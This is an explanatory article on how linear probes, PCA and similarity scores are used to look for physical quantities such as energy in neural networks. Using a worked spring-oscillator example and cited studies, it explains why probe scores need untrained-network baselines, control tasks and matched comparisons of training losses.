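# Linear probes, activation geometry and whether the training objective makes neural networks encode physical structure

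## Reading physical quantities from a neural network

A neural network that predicts the swing of a pendulum or the flow of a fluid computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output. Researchers search these numbers for physical quantities such as energy, force or viscosity, usually with a linear probe, which is a linear regression from the intermediate numbers to the chosen quantity. A successful regression alone does not show that the network has learned some physics, although many papers conclude that it does. Nor is it enough to show that one training goal yields physical structure and another only surface patterns, as some papers conclude after comparing networks with different goals. One of the simplest systems in mechanics shows why.

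### A network that predicts an oscillator

Take a mass on a frictionless spring, in units where the mass and the spring constant both equal 1. Its position x and velocity v together make up its state. Its energy, E = (x² + v²)/2, stays constant as the mass moves, and physicists call such a quantity conserved, or an invariant. On a plot of v against x, the state travels round a circle of radius √(2E). After a time step Δt the new state is

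x′ = x cos Δt + v sin Δt

v′ = v cos Δt − x sin Δt

which is a rotation of the point (x, v) through the angle Δt. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, used the same system, with varying frequencies, to study transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A much smaller network will do here.

The network takes x and v as inputs and predicts x′ and v′. It has a hidden layer of, say, 50 units between input and output. Each unit multiplies x and v by separate weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum, so unit i produces hᵢ = σ(aᵢx + bᵢv + cᵢ). The output layer computes each prediction as a weighted sum of the 50 results. The hidden layer's activation for one input is the list (h₁, …, h₅₀), which can be treated as a point in 50-dimensional space. The layer's geometry is the arrangement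 of these points for many inputs.

The weights start at random values. A training objective, or loss, measures how wrong the outputs are. Here it is the squared difference between the predicted and true next state, averaged over many examples. Training computes how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This is called next-state prediction. The loss contains no term for E or for the hidden layer, so any activations that lead to the right outputs give the same loss.

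To look for the energy E, a researcher freezes the network's weights, feeds the network a few thousand states and records the activations. The researcher then fits E as a weighted sum of the 50 activations on some of the states and tests the fit on the rest. The score is R², the share of the variance in E that the fit explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for one no better than guessing the mean.

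The same regression on the raw inputs would fail. The states (x, v) and (−x, −v) have equal energy, but a weighted sum of x and v changes sign between them, so R² is zero when the states are spread evenly around the origin. The hidden units compute nonlinear functions of the inputs, and a weighted sum of 50 such functions can come close to x² + v². But this is true of almost any 50 nonlinear functions, including those that random weights and biases produce, so a linear probe may be able to read the energy before training. The energy may also be irrelevant to the task, since the rotation formula contains cos Δt and sin Δt but not E, and a network can apply it exactly without computing the energy.

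### Physical structure and surface patterns

In this field, "physical structure" in practice means a quantity or law that holds across conditions. The rotation rule is an example because it is correct at every amplitude. A surface pattern is a regularity tied to the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the general version of a surface pattern a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions.

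If every training example comes from an oscillation of amplitude 1, then x² + v² always equals 1. A network could learn either the rotation or the rotation multiplied by (x² + v²) and have zero error on the training data. But if the mass is released from x = 2, the second rule gives predictions four times too large. The two rules can be distinguished only on out-of-distribution states, which come from conditions the training data did not cover. Because x² + v² is twice the energy E, a network that followed the second rule would compute the energy and use it in every prediction, but would still have the wrong law of motion.

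Physics is a good place to study such cases because the equations for the ground truth are known. Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* that such equations are hard to write down in image recognition or language. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) check their probes against exact formulas for the conserved quantities of six systems. Simulation also lets researchers build the comparisons they need. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) took the starting states of simulated fluid flows and evolved them under invented linear dynamics that do not conserve energy, to see what a network would encode without the physics.

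Knowing a system's physical quantities in advance has a drawback, because researchers tend to test for the ones they already know. If the oscillator's energy E is constant along its path, so is any function of E. A network that stored the radius √(2E) would hold the same information, yet a linear probe for E would score somewhat below 1.

### Early work: probes and narrow layers

Layer-by-layer probing comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers and trained these classifiers without letting them affect the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured. Training directly pushed only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the gradual improvement in earlier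 layers was a by-product.

Early work in physics instead forced all the information through a layer of very few units. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, in which an encoder network compresses observations into a few numbers. A decoder network receives those numbers and a question, such as "where will the particle be at time t?", and must answer without access to the observations.

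SciNet was trained on damped pendulums whose spring constant and damping varied between examples. Given 50 positions from the first five seconds, it predicted positions up to ten seconds with an error below 2% of the amplitude. Its narrow layer had three units. After training, one unit varied almost linearly with the damping, another varied with the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant. For a collision between a free particle and one on a rotating rod, a single unit stored the total angular momentum, which a physicist would use to calculate one particle's path from the other's.

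In SciNet's best-known result, the network received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

Nobody gave SciNet these quantities, but the design of the experiments did much to produce them. In the pendulum experiment, the loss included a term that favours statistically independent units and lets unneeded ones become inactive. Iten and colleagues note that the textbook variables appear if the physical parameters vary independently in the training data. In the solar system experiment, the stored numbers could change over time only by the addition of a constant. The simulated orbits were circles, so the angles seen from the Sun advanced by a constant amount each week, while the angles seen from Earth did not.

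Wetzel and colleagues looked for conserved quantities with a Siamese network, two copies of one network with the same weights. They trained it to decide whether two observations of position and velocity came from the same trajectory. Each copy reduces one observation to a single number f, and the output depends only on the squared difference between the two numbers. The loss is low when f stays the same along a trajectory and differs between trajectories, which is close to the definition of a conserved quantity.

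For a planet in a gravitational field, the network reached about 97% accuracy on test data. Wetzel and colleagues then fitted f with polynomials in the inputs. Linear terms explained nothing, quadratic terms gave an R² of 0.99, and the dominant part of the fit was xv_y − yv_x, the angular momentum. f did not correlate with the energy, which is also conserved, because one invariant was enough for the task. When they generated new data in which every trajectory had the same angular momentum, f correlated with the energy instead. The polynomial fit then failed, and they recovered the formula only after adding 1/r, the inverse distance from the centre, to the inputs, a term a physicist would know to try.

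They ran a similar test on events in special relativity. The network learned the spacetime interval, the one combination of time and position on which all observers agree. When they held the interval fixed, the network's accuracy dropped to 57%, barely above chance, as expected if no other invariant exists.

Wetzel and colleagues argue that such a network has learned to "understand" physical concepts rather than merely match patterns. The experiments support the narrower claim that the network uses the quantity f computes. Everything it outputs passes through f, so when f is the angular momentum, the network certainly uses angular momentum. But the loss nearly specified that f should be an invariant. Liao and Cao instead trained a network with a two-unit bottleneck to predict a pendulum's next state, and those units encoded the state. A linear probe for energy had an R² of about 0.003, although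 energy can be calculated from the state with a nonlinear formula.

In the oscillator, E determines which circle a state lies on, so it is enough to decide whether two states lie on the same circle. Predicting the next state also requires knowing where on the circle the mass is.

In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) compressed short stretches of pendulum video into a few numbers that have to predict one another, without reconstructing the images. They obtained two coordinates that line up with the angle and the angular velocity. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, Saltzis and Tefas (2026) designed a network whose prediction loss on the training data reaches zero if and only if its internal variables are conserved quantities. Low-degree polynomials in those variables recovered the energy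 of an oscillator, a pendulum and a system with no complete set of conservation laws, each with an R² of at least 0.944.

### Three questions about a decoded quantity

Most networks are not designed this way and have no narrow layer. Their hidden layers hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a good probe score leaves three separate questions unanswered.

**Is the quantity decodable?** A quantity is decodable when a probe can recover it from the activations. Alain and Bengio phrase this as whether a given part of the model contains any information about a factor. A linear probe detects only information that is encoded linearly. In the pendulum example, the two-unit layer encoded the state, which determines the energy, but the linear probe could not recover the energy.

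**Did training produce the encoding, and did this loss in particular?** Answering this requires a null network, which has the same shape but is untrained or was trained on something else. In a small digit classifier, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers already cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Modgil found a direction in an untrained network that followed the energy of a fluid with a correlation of 0.948. The correlation is high because this energy is half the mean square of the velocities in the input. Other quantities do need training. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied networks whose loss penalises violations of a known equation. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, probes recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.99 in these networks and 0.15 in null networks.

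A comparison with untrained networks shows that training mattered, but not that a particular loss did. Showing that requires changing only the loss and keeping the architecture, data and probe fixed. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) reports a control of this kind, though with a single training run for each loss. Training the network directly on the mass, drag and stiffness of simulated objects made all three easier to decode. With a loss based on reconstructing pixels, the decoding score was 0.57 for stiffness but only 0.04 for drag. Liao and Cao found a larger difference in networks that model a wave. A probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.13 after the network was trained to predict the next state, and 0.99 after it was trained on the energy itself.

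To test whether the network uses the encoded quantity, the researcher has to intervene by editing the frozen network's activations and watching the output. In the oscillator network, one could change an activation so that the probe reads E = 2 instead of 0.5. If the prediction depends on the encoded energy, the predicted state should move from the circle of radius 1 to the circle of radius 2.

Kantamneni and colleagues treat intervention as the strongest of four criteria. The other three are that the quantity is encoded, that networks which encode it better also perform better, and that it explains most of the variation in some hidden state. In their warm-up task, where transformers had to infer the slope w in y = wx from examples, most of the larger models encoded w well, but editing it changed the output as intended in only 4 of 25 models.

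Evidence is mixed on whether networks use the physical quantities that can be read from them. Liao and Cao read a pendulum's energy with an R² of 1.00 from a network that predicts the pendulum's next state, then overwrote it with the energy of a different state. The prediction moved no more than after an edit in a random direction. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, found evidence of such use in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Erasing all the standard jet measurements from its internal representation lowered accuracy from 0.746 to 0.413, while erasing random subspaces of the same size lowered it only to 0.699.

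That network does use known physics, but its internal versions of some measurements it relies on don't behave like the real ones. These measurements, such as the jet's mass, by definition stay the same when one particle splits into two travelling in the same direction. When Neeraj and Sarkar made such splits in the input, the internal versions shifted as much as the network's internal count of particles did.

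## Linear probes and the comparisons that give a score meaning

A probe's score depends on the network, but also on the fitting method, the states the researcher samples and the width of the layer. To interpret the score, readers need to know how the researcher fitted the probe and what scores probes got with other networks, labels and test sets.

### Fitting a probe

For each state, the researcher starts with the oscillator network's 50 activations and the true energy y. Some units vary over a much larger range than others, so the researcher standardises each activation by subtracting the unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The resulting list of 50 numbers for state i is zᵢ.

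Ridge regression then finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·zᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error of the readout. In the second, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. The solution is

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀ(y − ȳ), b = ȳ

where the rows of Z are the standardised activations, I is the identity matrix and ȳ is the mean energy. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which works badly when units rise and fall together. It can give two nearly identical units huge weights of opposite sign, which cancel on the training states but not on new ones. The penalty discourages this.

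Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the training states into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four and score it on the fifth, repeat this with each part held out in turn, and keep the λ with the best average score. How they choose λ can change a conclusion. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, read the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from DINOv3, an image network. With a fixed penalty, R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. When they cross-validated the penalty, the untrained copy's score doubled to 0.66. The untrained copy's activations vary less, so a probe needs larger weights, which the fixed penalty had suppressed.

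The final score comes from held-out states:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is now the mean of the held-out energies. On held-out data R² can fall below zero. Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, probed the video generator Wan 2.2 for the velocities of moving objects and got an average R² of about −15, far worse than guessing the mean every time. The means, standard deviations and λ must all come from the training states, or information about the test states leaks into the fit.

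The researcher repeats this for every layer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, read hand joint angles from image networks. R² was between 0.11 and 0.28 at layer 4, rose to about 0.55 at layers 16 to 20, then dipped slightly at the end.

Reporting only the best layer inflates the score, because some layer will do well by luck. Jain and Wu fitted 150 probes for acceleration, one for each combination of layer and noise level. The best had an R² of 0.35, but the average was −0.001. Choosing the layer on separate data from those used for the score avoids this problem. When Shkolnikov did so, the score of the image network DINOv2 fell from 0.523 to 0.494, which moved it from above Gemma 3 to below it.

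The gap between two networks' probe scores can also depend on the number of labelled examples. *PhyLatent* (2026) compares two networks that model a robot moving a cube. With 1% of the probe's training data, their R² values were 0.27 and 0.61. With all of it, they were 0.74 and 0.87, so the gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.13.

### Why researchers prefer a linear probe

A small neural network that receives the oscillator's x and v can learn to compute x² + v². Used as a probe, it would find the energy in any layer that preserves x and v, even if that layer had not computed it. More generally, if a layer loses no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A linear probe can only weight and add the activations, so any nonlinear step must have happened in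 the network being probed.

Jain and Wu's probes for object position show the difference. They compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer of their own:

| Network | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Trained | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The trained network leads by 0.32 with a linear probe but by only 0.11 with a nonlinear one, because the nonlinear probe learns much of the transformation that the network would otherwise have to learn in training.

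Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found a worse case in networks that predict properties of molecules. Steier wanted to know what these networks encode about the arrangement of a molecule's atoms, apart from which elements it contains. Steier used linear regression to predict each activation from the molecule's composition, subtracted the prediction and probed what remained. As a check, Steier probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, still recovered it with an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. The subtraction had removed only the linear effect of composition, so the trees could reconstruct the mass from the nonlinear effects that remained.

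A linear probe misses anything encoded nonlinearly, such as the energy in the pendulum network with a two-unit layer. Researchers can report both linear and nonlinear probes, but a high nonlinear score means little unless the same probe does worse on the raw inputs and on an untrained network.

A probe's weights should also stay the same at every time step. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that a probe whose weights change over time may approximate the physics by itself. In their simulation of a red supergiant star, letting the weights change raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.91 to 0.95.

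### How an untrained layer can encode energy

The oscillator is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how well a linear probe can read energy from an untrained layer. Let x and v be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The energy E = (x² + v²)/2 then has mean ⟨E⟩ = 1, where ⟨ ⟩ denotes an average.

Start with a linear readout of x and v themselves. Because x and v are uncorrelated, the best weight on x is its covariance with E divided by its variance. The covariance is

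cov(x, E) = ½⟨x³⟩ + ½⟨x⟩⟨v²⟩ − ⟨x⟩⟨E⟩ = 0

because ⟨x⟩ and ⟨x³⟩ are both zero for a distribution symmetric around zero. The same holds for v. The best linear readout is therefore the constant 1, and R² = 0.

Next, we put four hidden units between the inputs and the probe. They compute max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, v) and max(0, −v). This function, called a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is among the most common functions in neural networks. The weights are all 1 or −1, and none have been trained.

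Adding the first two units gives |x|, and adding the other two gives |v|, so a linear readout can use both. It can also recover x and v by subtraction, but these don't help it predict E because they are uncorrelated with E, |x| and |v|.

Consider how well |x| predicts x². For a standard normal variable, ⟨|x|⟩ = √(2/π), ⟨x²⟩ = 1, ⟨|x|³⟩ = 2√(2/π) and ⟨x⁴⟩ = 3. Therefore

cov(|x|, x²) = 2√(2/π) − √(2/π) = √(2/π)

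var(|x|) = 1 − 2/π

var(x²) = 3 − 1 = 2

With one predictor, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

R² = (2/π) / [2(1 − 2/π)] = 1/(π − 2) ≈ 0.88

The same calculation applies to v. Since x and v are independent and contribute equally to E, R² for the energy is also 0.88.

The fitted readout is E ≈ 1.10(|x| + |v|) − 0.75, which is a poor formula for energy. It gives a mass at rest an energy of −0.75. On the circle of radius 1, where the true energy is always 0.5, the readout varies between 0.35 and 0.80 during every quarter turn, so it isn't conserved.

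Adding more ReLU units in random directions raises R² to at most 0.91 if all the biases are zero. With varied biases, R² can approach 1 as the layer widens. To test how many units this takes, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two coordinates through fixed random cosine functions and then through an untrained ReLU network. A linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Many networks in use have layers of several hundred or several thousand units.

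### Comparing with raw inputs and other networks

The easiest comparison is to fit the same probe to the network's raw inputs, which shows whether the quantity was already linearly readable there. In the supergiant simulation, Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the true energy and a linear readout of the raw inputs, compared with 0.91 for the activations. But this comparison alone would be misleading in the ReLU example, where the score rises from 0 to 0.88 between the input and the hidden layer without any training.

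Probing an untrained network shows how much of a score is possible without training. A probe on Jain and Wu's untrained copy of Wan reached 0.39 for position because the network's input, a compressed version of the video, already has a spatial layout. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result for particle tracks in nuclear-physics detectors, where probes on untrained networks did much better than a naive classifier. Training improved scores more for ResNet, an image architecture, than for PointNet, which takes in sets of points.

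Comparing trained and untrained networks can also show where training helped most. With the fixed penalty, probes on untrained DINOv3 had an R² of 0.41 for the positions of people and 0.17 for those of the smaller animals. Probes on the trained network scored close to 0.9 for both, so training raised the score more for the animals.

Comparing a network with null networks trained on other tasks tests whether its particular task mattered. Patil and colleagues included networks trained on other equations in their null set and counted a result only if it beat 95% of that set. This test cannot work if the quantity is too easy to decode. For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth spreading bump, probes reached an R² near 1 on every network.

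### Random networks and other interpretability measures

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, stands for one recognisable concept. To check, they have a language model describe each latent from examples that activate it, then test whether the description correctly identifies new examples that activate it.

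Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for randomised models as for trained ones. The scores fell close to chance when they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so the measure detects some structure, but much of that structure seems to come from the text rather than from training.

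The latents in trained and random models did differ in what they responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they responded to only one or a few words at every depth. A high average score therefore did not show that the random models had only the simplest kind of latent.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze parts of it at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when single latents were used as probes for concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 in tests that edited the model through the autoencoder's latents. So even success at editing did not show that the autoencoder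 had found the model's own features.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

An untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the architecture, while a control task shows how much could come from the probe memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang designed a control task for probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model ELMo. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

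A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer therefore raised accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points but reduced selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, from 26.0 to 4.5. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

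*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random control tags reflects the probe alone. A layer that stores the identity of each word also makes those tags easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated fit then gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high.

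Physical states rarely repeat exactly, so they have no equivalent of a word that recurs in many sentences, and the researcher has to work out what else a probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed this problem for the steps of a language model's reasoning, where earlier steps were more likely to have a positive label. One control gave all states at the same step a single random label, to measure how much a probe could gain from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels only among states at the same step. For the oscillator, a similar control would give each trajectory the energy of another trajectory chosen at random.

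Many studies instead shuffle the labels across all states. This is a weak test for fields (quantities with a value at every point in space and time) because most fields vary smoothly. A wide layer of smooth functions, trained or untrained, can fit almost any smooth field. Shuffling turns the field into noise, which no readout can predict on held-out points. A readout therefore scores higher on the real field than on the shuffled one, whatever the network has learned. Patil and colleagues rejected the test for this reason after every field in their data passed it easily.

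Jain and Wu's results show the same weakness. With shuffled labels, R² was close to zero for both the trained and untrained networks. Compared only with that baseline, the untrained network's R² of 0.39 for position would count as a positive result.

A better control keeps the labels changing smoothly over time and breaks only their link to the states. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label sequences between examples, so each sequence still changes realistically. The control must also use the network's activations. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) instead gives the shuffled-label probe the true physical state, and every model shares the same control. This puts the errors on a common scale but doesn't show whether one model's activations are easier to memorise from than another's.

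### Choosing the test states

If a simulation records the oscillator 100 times per swing, neighbouring states are almost identical. A random split puts one neighbour in the training set and the other in the test set, so a probe can score well by interpolating between them. Splitting by trajectory prevents this. Jain and Wu split by video, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) also keeps related examples together during cross-validation.

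Patil and colleagues randomly split the points of each solution between training and test sets, so their R² values partly measure interpolation within a solution. Their null networks had the same advantage, so the comparison between networks is more reliable than the scores themselves.

Different trajectories can still have the same value of a physical parameter. If many oscillators in the data have the same frequency, a probe for frequency may only have to recognise frequencies it was trained on. A stricter split puts all examples with the same value entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) does this for the target power of simulated reactors and turbines, grouping cases whose targets agree to within 0.01 megawatts.

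An out-of-distribution test is stricter because it detects readouts that approximate a quantity only over the range of the training data. The four-unit readout of the oscillator's energy fails this test. At a radius of 10, the true energy is 50 but the readout gives between 10 and 15, because the readout grows in proportion to the radius while the energy grows with the radius squared.

Kutluozen and colleagues instead drew the same scene layouts in two visual styles, fitted probes on one style and tested them on the other. The correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for trained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. The trained network kept its advantage, which suggests that it encodes position in partly the same way in both styles. However, correlation ignores errors of scale, and R², which includes them, fell as low as −58.8 on the new style. After they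 rescaled the readouts using half of the new data, R² for the trained network was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, against at most 0.02 for the untrained copy.

### Isolating the effect of a loss

To isolate the effect of a loss, the researcher should match the two sets of networks on data, architecture, layer widths, random seeds and accuracy at a common task.

Differences in training data are easy to overlook when comparing probe scores. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a network trained to predict its own summaries of future frames with a model built on DINOv2. Probes on the DINOv2-based model did well on some physical properties. But DINOv2 had trained on about 124 million images, roughly a hundred times as much data as the other network, so we can't tell from the scores which loss is better.

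Shkolnikov concludes that the training objective matters more than the architecture for reading hand angles. In a fair comparison, two architectures trained on the same images with the same kind of labels scored 0.38 and 0.41. The evidence on objectives is weaker, because the networks trained without such labels, which scored about 0.55, also had different training data. More data alone raised one of the networks trained with labels from 0.41 to 0.46, about a third of the gap to 0.55.

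Width has to match because wider layers are easier to read even when untrained. Using the same seeds starts both networks from the same weights, and using several seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance. Accuracy has to match because a network that predicts badly may encode little about energy only because it hasn't finished learning. The values of two different losses aren't comparable, so the researcher needs a shared measure of accuracy, such as the error in predicting the oscillator's next state. If one of the networks isn't trained to predict that state, the researcher can fit the same small output network to both sets of frozen activations.

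Steier comes close to this design, with two versions each of the PaiNN and MACE architectures. One version was trained on the molecules' total energy and the other on the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. Steier probed all four models for the gap after removing the effect of composition. Switching the training target from the gap to total energy lowered R² from 0.53 to 0.31 for PaiNN and from 0.44 to 0.08 for MACE.

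The loss clearly mattered, but the higher-scoring networks were trained to predict the gap, which was also the probe's target. That training will tend to make the gap easy to read from the last layer. The result therefore doesn't show that training on the gap makes a network encode molecular structure better in general. To test that, the probe should target quantities that neither loss contains.

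The same caution applies to *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), by Zhu, Penachio and colleagues. They trained the same network with and without an extra loss term that trained it on the positions of objects, and found that the term strengthened the link between the network's activations and those positions.

Even a well-matched comparison can miss a difference if the probe's R² is the only measure. Kutluozen and colleagues trained one architecture to output two coordinates, with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the activations with an R² of 1.00 in both cases. They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the coordinates. The coordinates explained 99% of the variance in the activations with weight decay but only 78% without it, so the other 22% had no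 linear relation to the coordinates.

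## Principal components and the shape of activations

A probe can find only a quantity that the researcher has thought to look for. Principal-component analysis (PCA) instead finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and researchers then look for physical meaning in those directions. The results depend on how strongly the layer scales each quantity, and many different scalings give exactly the same outputs.

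### How PCA works

Suppose a researcher records a layer's activations for n states in a table H, with one row per state and one column per unit. The first step is to subtract each column's mean, which centres the cloud of points on the origin. The next is to compute the covariance matrix

C = HᵀH / n

whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of units i and j. The researcher then finds the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u that satisfy Cu = λu. They are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the activations along its direction. Sorted from the largest λ to the smallest, these directions are the principal components. Component k explains a share λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) of the total variance.

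Projecting the activations onto the first two principal components gives a scatter plot with one point per state, and researchers can colour each point by a physical quantity such as energy. If the colour changes steadily from one side to the other, the quantity varies along a direction of high variance. Rings of colour suggest a nonlinear relation between the quantity and the two components. If the colours look random, the quantity may still vary along components that the plot leaves out.

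The untrained four-unit layer from the previous section shows how misleading such a plot can be. Its first two components are x/√2 and v/√2, each with variance 0.5. The last two are |x|/√2 and |v|/√2, each with variance 0.18. The first two therefore explain 73% of the variance, and plotting them reproduces the plane of position and velocity. Coloured by energy, the plot shows perfect concentric rings.

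The layer is untrained, although it seems to have learned to represent energy. A linear probe for energy on the two plotted components has an R² of 0. The probe scored 0.88 on the full layer because of |x| + |v|, which lies entirely in the two components that the plot leaves out.

### How rescaling changes the picture

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (q, 0.1E), where q and E are independent and have unit variance. The variances of the two activations are 1 and 0.01, so E accounts for about 1% of the total. A researcher who kept only enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance would discard E. A linear probe with a weight of 10 on the second unit recovers E exactly.

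If we now multiply the first unit by 0.1 and the second by 10, the layer holds (0.1q, E). A next layer that computed 2q + 3E with weights 2 and 30 can compute it with weights 20 and 3 instead. The output is then the same for every input, and so is any loss that depends only on the output, but E now carries 99% of the variance.

More generally, multiplying the activations h by any invertible matrix Q and replacing the next layer's weights W with WQ⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WQ⁻¹Qh = Wh. The R² of a probe fitted without a penalty doesn't change either, because its weights can compensate for Q in the same way. With a ridge penalty, R² can change, because reading a quantity on a small scale takes large weights, which the penalty discourages. PCA's shares of variance stay the same only if Q is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

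Standardising each unit before PCA would help in this example, giving q and E half the variance each. It fails when units mix the two quantities. If the two units are q + 0.1E and q − 0.1E, they already have the same variance, so standardising doesn't change their relative scale and E again accounts for only 1% of the total variance.

A nonlinear function between layers limits which remixings a network can produce exactly. But with ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the output. The example uses this kind of rescaling. Training with two different losses could therefore produce one plot dominated by energy and another where energy isn't visible, even though both layers contain the same information and both networks compute the same function.

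### Similarity scores and intrinsic dimension

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar the geometries of two layers are, from 0 to 1. If X and Y are the centred activation tables for the same states, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when pairs of states that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. The layers may have different widths, and researchers can also use CKA to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a single layer.

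CKA has the same weakness as PCA. The layers (q, 0.1E) and (0.1q, E) have the same content, but their CKA score is 0.02, close to the minimum. After dividing each matrix product by n, the numerator is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the denominator is almost exactly 1.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud of activations. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although PCA needs two components to describe it. The dimension can be estimated from how the number of neighbours around each point grows with distance. Doubling a small distance roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. Invertible remixing leaves the true dimension unchanged, but an estimate from limited data can miss a direction with very little variance.

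In the oscillator network, every activation is a function of x and v, so the intrinsic dimension is at most 2 regardless of the layer's width or the loss. A low intrinsic dimension therefore reflects the inputs and occurs even in an untrained network.

### Different geometries for the same function

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible error in a linear network with two layers of weights, ŷ = W₂W₁x. In most of these solutions, the hidden activations can take almost any arrangement. To illustrate this, they took a task that places items in a hierarchy and picked an optimal solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

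The arrangement is fixed only under further conditions. The optimal solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same geometry, apart from rotations and reflections, and the training data determine it. The same is true of the optimal solutions with the smallest hidden activations and output weights, though their geometry is slightly different. Braun and colleagues showed that robustness to random noise in the weights selects solutions of this second kind. Neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor low error on new data fixes the geometry.

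Some optimal solutions keep input information that the task doesn't need, while those with the smallest weights discard it. Probe scores for a quantity irrelevant to the output can therefore differ between two equally accurate networks trained with the same loss. A fair comparison of losses also has to use the same weight decay for each.

In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks drift among equally good solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. R² depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. A linear readout fitted at the start of the drift soon failed, although the network's output never changed.

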